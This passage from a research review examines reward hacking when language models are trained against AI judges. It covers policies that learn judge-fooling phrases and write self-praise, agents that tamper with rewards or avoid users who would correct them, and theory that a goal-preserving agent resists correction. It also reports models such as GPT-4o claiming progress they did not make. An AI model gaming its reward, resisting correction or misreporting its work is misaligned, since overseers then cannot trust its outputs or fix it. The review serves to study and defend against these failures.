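independent ones. For nine judges to be worth two, $\rho$ has to be about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only $1/\rho$, or about 2.3.

Training a policy against the panel, which Kohli did not do, would probably make matters worse. When Zhou used three judges for the reward, the policy's errors became more convincing to all three. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K with its own current version as the judge. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training with an answer key, but with further training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy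 had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training.

### Retraining the judge on answers that fool it

If developers can find the answers that fool a judge, they can add them to its training data with the right labels. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, ACL, July 2026) presents REFORM, a method that uses the reward model itself to find these answers.

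To find bad answers that the reward model overrates, the method starts with a policy trained to prefer bad answers. At each position, it takes the policy's five most likely next tokens and picks one that the reward model scores highly while keeping the text fluent. To find good answers that the reward model underrates, it uses a well-behaved policy and picks tokens that the reward model scores low. It keeps an answer only if the reward model misranks it against the other answer in its pair. The search covers 5% of the original training pairs, and the training set grows by about 10%.

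REFORM made reward models 35–45% more robust on average when the researchers padded answers or repeated, misspelled or capitalised harmful words. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell slightly, from 68.8% to 67.0% on one dataset and from 63.3% to 62.7% on another. But REFORM requires training the reward model from scratch. Fine-tuning the existing one on the new examples took less computation but reduced its accuracy to 51.5%, little better than guessing. REFORM also did slightly worse on capitalisation. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim it protects against every kind of rewording.

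Policies trained with the new reward model gave somewhat less harmful answers, but the main experiments did not test how long it would withstand a policy trained to exploit it. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) ran that test on a similar method. Policies stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary RLHF, though their best results improved only slightly. About 1,000 adversarial examples worked best, and adding more made the policies worse.

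Fixing a single flaw may delay exploitation only briefly. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* reports that blocking the flaw a policy had exploited first delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps in a run of 300, because the policy switched to another flaw.

### Training the judge alongside the policy

Co-training repeats the repair throughout the run, so the judge can learn from each new trick as it appears. Changing the judge does not help if it gets no new information about which answers are right. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference in accuracy between a frozen judge and one that shared the policy's changing weights, and the run that collapsed used the judge with changing weights.

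Methods that work usually add a source of correct labels or an opponent. *Cooper* (2025) trains the policy and reward model together, which worked better than using a fixed reward model or fixed rules alone. But its reward model needs reference answers, and another language model must help produce its training data. Debate training closed about 45% of the gap to training with an answer key. It needs no correct labels, but it learns more slowly, partly because only about half of each batch trains the model to solve problems.

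A model rewarded for both solving problems and judging solutions can also earn an easy reward for judging by writing obviously wrong solutions and then rejecting them. *V1* (2026) trains a model to solve problems and to predict which of its own solutions are correct, using correct answers as the standard. Joint training improved the model's solutions, but only with safeguards against this kind of behavior.

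### Checking against hidden correct answers

None of these defences is reliable enough to use without checking that it works. Developers can audit a training run with a hidden answer key, as Zhou did. If the judge's pass rate rises and accuracy does not, the policy is fooling the judge.

An audit of 200 questions is enough to detect the gap of more than 70 percentage points in Zhou's most extreme run, but not a gap of 2 or 3 points, because the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 3.5 points with that many questions. An exposure check before training also takes little compute, though it only covers tricks that somebody has already thought of. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* used 4,000 sampled answers per policy and set of problems, about 5% of the number in one training run.

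An audit can show developers when to stop, but it doesn't repair the judge. Rentschler and Roberts instead showed the judge the right answer on 10% of training prompts, and the late collapse disappeared. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems, so 1% would be about 75 answers, which makes this the effective repair that takes the least work in any of these studies.

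Surprisingly few answers were enough, given that the policy could still fool the judge on the other 99% of prompts. One possible reason is that once a trick works on every answer in a group, all the answers get nearly the same reward and the group has little effect on training. The few prompts with known answers would then have more influence. Rentschler and Roberts did not test this explanation, and they showed the effect only on school maths. Developers would also need a separate set of answers for the audit, because answers the judge has seen are no longer hidden.

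Both uses require correct answers, which essays and business plans don't have. Developers can still have people read a random sample of the policy's output, which is how researchers at Meta and Yale found a policy that was fooling both its judge and their gold standard. Such reading works for obvious tricks but is less reliable for errors that people also find convincing.

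## What a model takes over from its judge

A policy can learn from its judge's verdicts without exploiting any weakness in them. It might pick up the judge's knowledge this way, but also the judge's mistakes and preferences. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, looked for each in 814 training runs.

The experiments used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer short factual questions from memory or reply "I don't know". An answer received a reward of 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" received 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing. The graders included an answer key, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and five judges of 8 to 13 billion parameters that did not see the correct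 answers.

### Knowledge about single answers

A grader's verdict on one answer had little effect on how the policy answered other questions. To test this for wrong answers, Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of them. By the end of training, the grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, so the policy had learned which ones the grader would accept. On new questions, the grader accepted 35–36% of the policy's wrong answers, the rate expected by chance.

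Correct verdicts hardly transferred to new questions either. As a baseline, the untrained model answered each new question 32 times and abstained on those where its answers agreed least, at the same rate as the trained policy. On a 100-point scale, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower than this baseline on average, and those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points higher. Yue and Vance estimate that a grader's knowledge corrects about one new answer in a hundred. Training mostly taught the policy to act on its own uncertainty without sampling 32 answers.

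### Doubts about a kind of question

At their default setting, judges accepted so many wrong answers that the policy learned never to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore made them stricter. In the strictest setting, a judge accepted only the 35% of the untrained model's answers that it rated most likely to be correct. For the Qwen judge, this meant a probability above 0.98, so it rejected the answer "Rome", which it rated at 0.96, for the capital of the Roman Republic.

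Seventeen training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered twelve correctly, and the Qwen judge rejected eleven of those answers. Before training, Llama could also correctly name the capitals of 187 former states outside the training questions. After training, it replied "I don't know" for 98% of them, including the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia, but continued to answer for almost all present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it still gave the right capital in 94% of the cases it had refused.

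To check that the twelve verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's decisions and changed only those twelve by hand. They did this at a more lenient setting, where the grader accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5% of the unseen capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them all. In the strictest setting, Llama also refused 62–95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

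### Why averages hide the loss

Questions about former states made up about 2% of the training set. If they are equally rare in a test, a policy that refuses all of them loses about two points of accuracy, which it can regain by answering more questions of other kinds.

Yue and Vance compared the judges' policies with policies that had trained on random rejections and abstained equally often. Per 100 new questions, the judges' policies withheld 25.5 known answers and the others withheld 26.6. But the judges' policies withheld most of the known answers in a category, while the others withheld answers of all kinds.

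A developer could mistake the loss for an improvement. With the Qwen judge at the more lenient setting, Llama scored about the same overall as with the default judge and gave only a third as many wrong answers. But it refused to answer 42% of the questions about capitals of former states when it knew the answer. Yue and Vance recommend counting refusals separately for each kind of question. Before training, developers can also check which kinds of consistent answers the judge mostly rejects.

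### A grader that knows nothing

If a policy learns so little from its grader's knowledge, a grader with no knowledge should do almost as well. Yue and Vance tested this with a majority vote. The untrained model answered each training question 32 times, and any answer given at least 20 times became the key. If no answer reached 20, only "I don't know" earned a reward. TTRL uses a similar vote, but Yue and Vance fixed the votes before training and let the policy abstain.

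The table shows Llama's results on one of the three datasets. A right answer scores 100 and "I don't know" scores 50.

| Grader | Score on new questions | Known former-state capitals refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 82.9 | 11 |
| Qwen judge, default setting | 81.7 | 0 |
| Qwen judge, strictest setting | 69.0 | 98 |

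Across both models and all three datasets, the majority vote scored 0.2 points below the answer key, well within the margin of error. The answer key therefore added almost nothing beyond what the model's agreement with itself provided. However, the vote does need some labelled answers to set the cutoff. On one dataset, Qwen often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly, and the vote scored 3.4 points below the key until the researchers raised the cutoff from 20 to 27.

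The policies in these runs had to learn when to answer, which is a narrower task than learning to reason or write. A strong KL penalty also kept them close to their starting point.

### Preferences about style and content

A preference for a certain form of answer can apply to any question, so it transfers easily. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a grader that favoured long answers made the policy's answers to new questions longer in all eight runs.

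Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that two equally accurate reward models can produce opposite faults in the policies trained against them. One was built on a small Qwen model and the other on a small Llama model, and neither could check facts. The Qwen reward model favoured confident details, and its policies invented information about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97–100% of tests. Policies trained against the Llama reward model, which favoured signs of diligence, invented far less but left 67–98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer instead.

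The policies did not become more likely to accept a user's wrong suggestion. Neither reward model penalised accepting one, but neither gave extra reward for it. A judge that fails to penalise a fault may therefore do less harm than one that rewards it.

### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

Judges tend to favour their own answers, but a strong model's answers are often better. Chen and colleagues also measured how often the preference is justified. On maths questions where only one of two answers was right, the largest Qwen2.5 model was correct 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer. It still chose its own answer in 86% of the cases where that answer was wrong, and in 73% of such cases on general knowledge questions.

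The two maths figures are compatible because the model is rarely wrong. Suppose its answer is right in 90 of 100 such comparisons, and it chooses that answer in all 90 and in 8 of the other 10. Then 90 of the 98 choices it makes in its own favour (92%) are correct, although it also chooses its own answer in 80% of the cases where that answer is wrong.

Even undeserved self-preference may have little to do with authorship, because a judge that cannot solve a problem may choose a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges chose the replacement nearly as often, which accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. The largest Qwen2.5 model still favoured its own wrong answers by 19 percentage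 points on general knowledge questions, while several smaller models showed no such preference.

Models can favor their own work even when the criteria are clear. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models to judge whether programs would pass specific tests. Most were more likely to overlook a failure in their own program than in an unrelated model's. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so, but these errors were rare, since 97% of its verdicts were correct.

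### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that learned from the judge or from a related model. For *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues trained small models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the results. Suppose GPT-4o and Gemini each give their own trainee a 60% win rate and the other's trainee 40%. Each judge then rates its own trainee 20% above the two judges' average of 50%, so the leakage score is 20%.

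The table shows how the score depends on the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data.

| Relation | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Data writer had trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3 |
| Same family and series | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series | 2.8 |

Shared style seems to explain part of the judges' leakage towards their own trainees, although the judges could not reliably recognise those trainees' answers. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic features reduced one pair's leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage towards their own trainees when paired with each other.

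These small models had learned to copy whole answers. When GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between pairs of answers, and the small models were trained on those choices with DPO, the score was 5.2%. Training on preferences alone therefore caused much less leakage than training on text. Even so, a model that supplied the training labels is a poor choice of judge for how much the training helped.

### Traits in unrelated data

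In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output, even though that output does not mention the trait. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). The researchers instructed a model to love owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the same base model on the numbers, without the instruction. The second copy often came to prefer owls too.

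Cloud and colleagues showed that a biased model can pass on a trait to a model trained on text it generated. Their result does not establish that a judge can pass on a trait through its scores.

Feng and colleagues found that restricting how far the second model can change may strengthen the effect. After ordinary fine-tuning on numbers from a model that preferred cats, the second model named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. The figure rose to 87% when training could change the model's weights only through a very small adapter. In a related experiment with DPO, a stronger penalty for diverging from the reference model also increased the transfer. Keeping a policy close to its starting point therefore does not reliably prevent it from picking up hidden traits.

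How much a model takes over from its judge depends heavily on whether the two share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer through numbers between OLMo and Qwen models, and Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer across base models.

### Whether scores alone can carry a trait

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that a model can take over its judge's preferences, at least when the two share a base model. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), an unbiased Qwen model wrote number sequences, and a copy instructed to love a certain animal chose between them. Training on these choices increased the policy's preference for that animal, and reversing the choices reduced it, though the effect was weak for pandas. But the researchers isolated the bias by subtracting a neutral judge's scores, a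 step that ordinary reward training does not include.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* used GRPO with full scores to train policies of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters that wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was a copy of the same model with a preference for one animal, and the reward was the likelihood it assigned to each list. The experiment compared each policy with another whose judge preferred a different animal, and found a shift towards the judge's animal in 17 of 46 valid settings at a 5% false-discovery rate. When both policies received the average of the two judges' scores, the shift disappeared in the two settings tested.

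The effects were small. A typical shift changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the policies' answers rarely changed. Judges that favored rude or harsh answers also shifted how some policies described their own manner, by up to one percentage point. The reward was the probability of a text, so it is unclear how strongly a judge that gives ordinary verdicts would pass on such traits.

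### When judge and policy share an origin

A judge's general preference for the policy's writing should matter less in training than in a comparison of different models, because in GRPO and DPO, the same bonus added to all the policy's answers to a prompt cancels out. Results from Wang and colleagues fit this. Reward models scored policies from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations higher, but those policies did not exploit them more. A gold standard did not support 41% of the Qwen policy's reward increase with the Qwen reward model and 43% with the Llama one. For the Llama policy, the shares were 61% with the Qwen reward model and 66% with the Llama one.

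Mistakes that the judge shares with the policy do not cancel out, because they favour some answers over others.

A judge that is an exact copy of the policy can reinforce the policy's hidden traits but has no new ones to pass on. However, developers often prompt or fine-tune the copy to act as a judge, and any side effects of that could reach the policy. In Magistrali and colleagues' experiment, a second round with the same biased judge strengthened the preference in some cases.

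### A judge from another family

The best argument for using a judge from another model family is that it seems to prevent this kind of transfer. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* did not establish transfer from a judge of another family in any setting. It did not establish transfer from a larger model in the policy's own family either, so sharing a base model may matter more than sharing a developer.

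*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) argues that a system trained against a judge from its own model family may learn to benefit from that judge's lenient reading of a rubric. When the study used a judge from another family to optimise prompts for ethical reasoning, its main judge and a third company's judge agreed more closely on the results. However, the study changed only prompts and covered only ethical reasoning.

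If a judge is capable, its model family may make little difference. *DRT* (2026) repeated its reinforcement learning with different judges and reached similar final accuracy, although these judges could compare against reference solutions. In *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), a Llama judge ranked the methods in the same order as the Qwen judge used in training.

Models from different companies can also reject the same correct answers, as well as accept the same convincing errors. Llama's 98% refusal rate came from training with a Qwen judge. A majority vote of five judges from different developers, set to be equally strict, still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers. The two policies trained with that vote refused 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they knew, while Llama refused 11% after training on its own majority vote.

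## What happens when the model also chooses the standard

In most of the experiments so far, the standard for a good answer came from outside the model, such as a five-point scale, a list of principles or an answer key. A model that learned its own reward function in the strongest sense would also decide what makes an answer good. Before today's language models existed, theorists showed that an agent with this freedom can have a reason to adopt whichever standard is easiest to meet.

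### An agent that can choose whom to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that has to learn its reward function while trying to maximise it. Its example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The parent's answer determines the child's reward function. The banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives 1, so the child can get more reward if the parent says "banker".

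How far the child can steer the outcome depends on what the parents would say.

| What the child expects | Type of learning process | Effect of choosing a parent |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | Uninfluenceable | None, because both parents would give the same answer |
| Each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss | Unriggable but influenceable | May change the answer, but not the odds |
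| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | Decides the career |

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not change:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here $h$ is the history of the agent's actions and observations, and $\mu$ is one way the world might be. $P(R \mid \mu)$ is the probability, fixed in advance, that $R$ is the right reward function in that world.

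The coin-toss case doesn't fit this formula. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". After asking either parent, the child becomes certain of that parent's answer, so no fixed $P(R \mid \mu)$ can match both outcomes.

Unriggability is a weaker condition. It requires the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with to be the same for every policy $\pi$:

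$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$$

In the coin-toss case, each parent says "banker" half the time, so the average is the same under every policy. The process is riggable when the average depends on the policy, as it does when the child knows what each parent will say.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and it is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins instead. The probability that the reward is for White winning is one half whether or not it swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and then loses.

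### What the theorems establish

Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never gives up reward with certainty, meaning that no other policy is guaranteed to do better under every reward function the agent might learn. A riggable process lacks this guarantee. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by one point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, since 10 − 1 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. But asking the father would have earned more under either function, with 10 points instead of 9 under the banker function and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor function. They prove that every riggable process leads to this kind of loss under some relabelling of its reward functions.

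They also prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent with the same average reward function, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. Both processes lead to the same best behaviour, so the equivalence doesn't make an unriggable process sensible, and the chess agent would still lose on purpose.

These results assume that the number of actions and observations is finite and that the agent knows how its actions affect what it will learn. The agent then picks the policy with the highest expected reward under whichever function it ends up with.

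The researchers also trained simple agents in a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. They treated the mother's answer as the correct standard. The table compares an ordinary agent with one whose reward function is what the mother would say if asked.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its own estimate | Its true score | Score of the other agent |
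|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, although it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Avoids asking and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the ordinary agent knows what the parents would say. But its reward function changes only when it asks them, so it does better by its own estimate if it never asks.

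The other agent illustrates a general remedy, which is to define the reward by what would have happened without the agent's interference. An agent that must maximise a reward someone will write down and put in an envelope in an hour can write the message itself, but forging it gains the agent nothing if the reward is what people would have written had they never switched it on. However, developers must then settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

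### Changing the goal and changing the signal

An agent might also rewrite its reward function directly. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. One command would replace its utility function, which scores outcomes as a reward function does, with one that always returns 1. Whether the program benefits from using the command depends on how it evaluates the future:

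- **A hedonistic agent** scores each future moment by the function it will have then. It uses the command, because every later moment then gets the highest possible score.
- **An ignorant agent** uses its present function but doesn't foresee how the change would affect its behaviour. It is indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident.
- **A realistic agent** uses its present function and does foresee the effect. It leaves its goal alone, because its future self would otherwise stop trying to win.

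The theorem about realistic agents covers only changes to the goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that the same agent might still hack the chess program so that it reports a win after every move. The agent would still have the goal of receiving chess rewards, but those rewards would no longer depend on how well it played.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. In one example, an agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent visits a user, who corrects the function. An ordinary agent changes the function to reward both and collects everything. An agent that protects its current function avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A third agent uses its current function but plans as if that function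 will never change. It has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects its function and it collects diamonds.

### Sixty runs with no criteria

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, let a language model set its own reward without giving it any criteria. The model was Qwen3.5-2B, a small model already trained as an assistant. After each answer, Zhong asked the model in a follow-up prompt what reward from 0 to 9 it would give, and used that number as the reward. One version of the prompt contained only this question, while the other also told the model that it was in training and could "use this chance to shape yourself".

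Zhong used GRPO for 600 steps on 2,400 prompts, with 16 answers to each. Most prompts were about the model itself, including its persona, welfare and introspection, and others were moral dilemmas. Zhong did 30 runs with each follow-up. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order.

The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen3.5 and denied having feelings. By the end of training, all 60 runs had diverged somewhat from one another. Some models described human-like feelings or bliss, one wrote as a Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. The names they gave themselves included Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China. One model wrote in its answer that its own work was "complete and well-structured" and deserved 10 out of 10.

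Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately. Many of the trained models answered "yes" to almost any question, so their claims to be conscious may reflect only that tendency. Zhong therefore also plotted the results without the models that said yes excessively. Even then, a change in what a model says about itself is not evidence of a change in what it experiences.

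### What the theory predicts for such a loop

The same weights wrote the answers and the ratings, so training on the answers could also change the standard. This makes the loop riggable in a loose sense. It also resembles the hedonistic agent, because the current version of the model scores each answer and nothing checks whether an earlier version would have given the same score. The theory therefore predicts that the standard will drift towards one that is easy to satisfy, the easiest being one that gives every answer a 9.

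The resemblance is limited because the theorems describe agents that plan ahead, whereas GRPO only makes highly rated answers more likely. Zhong also rewarded the rating reply only for giving a valid number, so a higher number did not earn that reply more reward. Any inflation of the ratings had to come from the answers or from side effects of training on them.

The self-praising run fits the prediction best. Praise in the answer gives the judge a reason to score it highly, which is closer to tampering with the reward function's input than to changing the function. Having the original model rate the final answers could help distinguish the two. If it also scored them highly, the trained model had learned to satisfy the old standard, but if it gave them low scores, the standard had probably changed.

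The theory does not predict which persona a run will end up with, since a standard that gives everything a 9 is compatible with all of them. Chance differences early in training may determine the persona. Before training, the model gave a single number in 71 of 248 test ratings, and 42 of those were a 9, so scores had little room to rise. But an arbitrary one-point difference can still have a large effect. Under the usual GRPO formula, if fifteen answers get an 8 and one gets a 9, the answer with the 9 has an advantage of +3.87 and the others have −0.26.

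A model's persona can also affect the standard. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) found that judges trained to have different characters gave different scores to identical stories. Anthropic's persona selection model may explain this variation, since it describes a language model as able to play many characters, including the assistant. A small push towards another character could change the ratings, and the new ratings could then reinforce that character.

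This explanation is plausible but untested here. Runs with random rewards would show how much of the variety comes from noise in training. Having all 60 final models rate the same answers would help show whether models with very different personas still apply the same standard.

### Could a well-trained model improve its own standard?

Zhong's experiment is a harsh test of the idea, since a developer would presumably start with a much more capable model and some account of what it should value. The theoretical case for letting a model choose its own standard goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber and Steve Omohundro. Schmidhuber designed a self-rewriting program that can change its goal only after proving that the change is useful by its current goal. Omohundro argued that a capable agent will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self shares them. *Model-based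 Utility Functions* (2011) and the 2016 theorem on realistic agents support their case under idealised conditions. By this reasoning, a model that already has good values should reject changes that are bad by those values.

The best evidence from real language models comes from *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026). Six models from 2024 and 2025 started with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. They repeatedly rewrote it, tested the new version and decided whether to continue. Across 54 runs, Stroganov asked them to become better by their own definition or to become happier, or gave them no goal.

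Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models and survived many revisions, more than 100 in one run. In the 18 runs with no goal, a search of 134 prompts found no language about domination, deception or seeking power. Both Claude models decided to stop in every run, usually after a few versions. These results are very different from Zhong's, in which the personas diverged.

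But a model can keep good values without improving on them. Stroganov sampled changes from the runs in which models were supposed to become better, and had each model compare answers written with its old and new prompts without knowing which was which. A preference counted only if the model still held it when the order of the answers was reversed.

| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
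|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Most of the Claude models' successes came from replacing the empty prompt, and their later changes had mixed results. GPT-4o repeatedly reported progress while its answers stayed about the same. In one run, Grok-4 added the words "health literacy" to a list and described the result as "a genuine step forward". The models also judged these results themselves, so the verdicts measure whether a model approves of its own changes, not whether people would.

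The values may have stayed stable largely because of the set-up. Each new prompt ran on the same weights, so the values from earlier training remained whatever the prompt said, whereas Zhong's loop changed the weights. Stroganov also measured what the prompts stated, not how the models behaved. And when the goal was happiness, 8 of the 18 final prompts no longer mentioned a user.

Another drawback of goal preservation as a defence is that it would protect mistakes along with good values if a model's training captured human values slightly wrongly. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong goal, and may even change itself so that it no longer learns.

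A more promising version of the idea treats the right standard as a fact about what people want, so the model can revise its standard only by learning more about what they want. In the 2019 analysis, an agent of this kind has a reason to seek better evidence about people's wishes and no reason to falsify it, as long as the evidence affects the agent only by informing it about those wishes. Its designers also have to give it a correct account of how people's words and choices relate to what they want.
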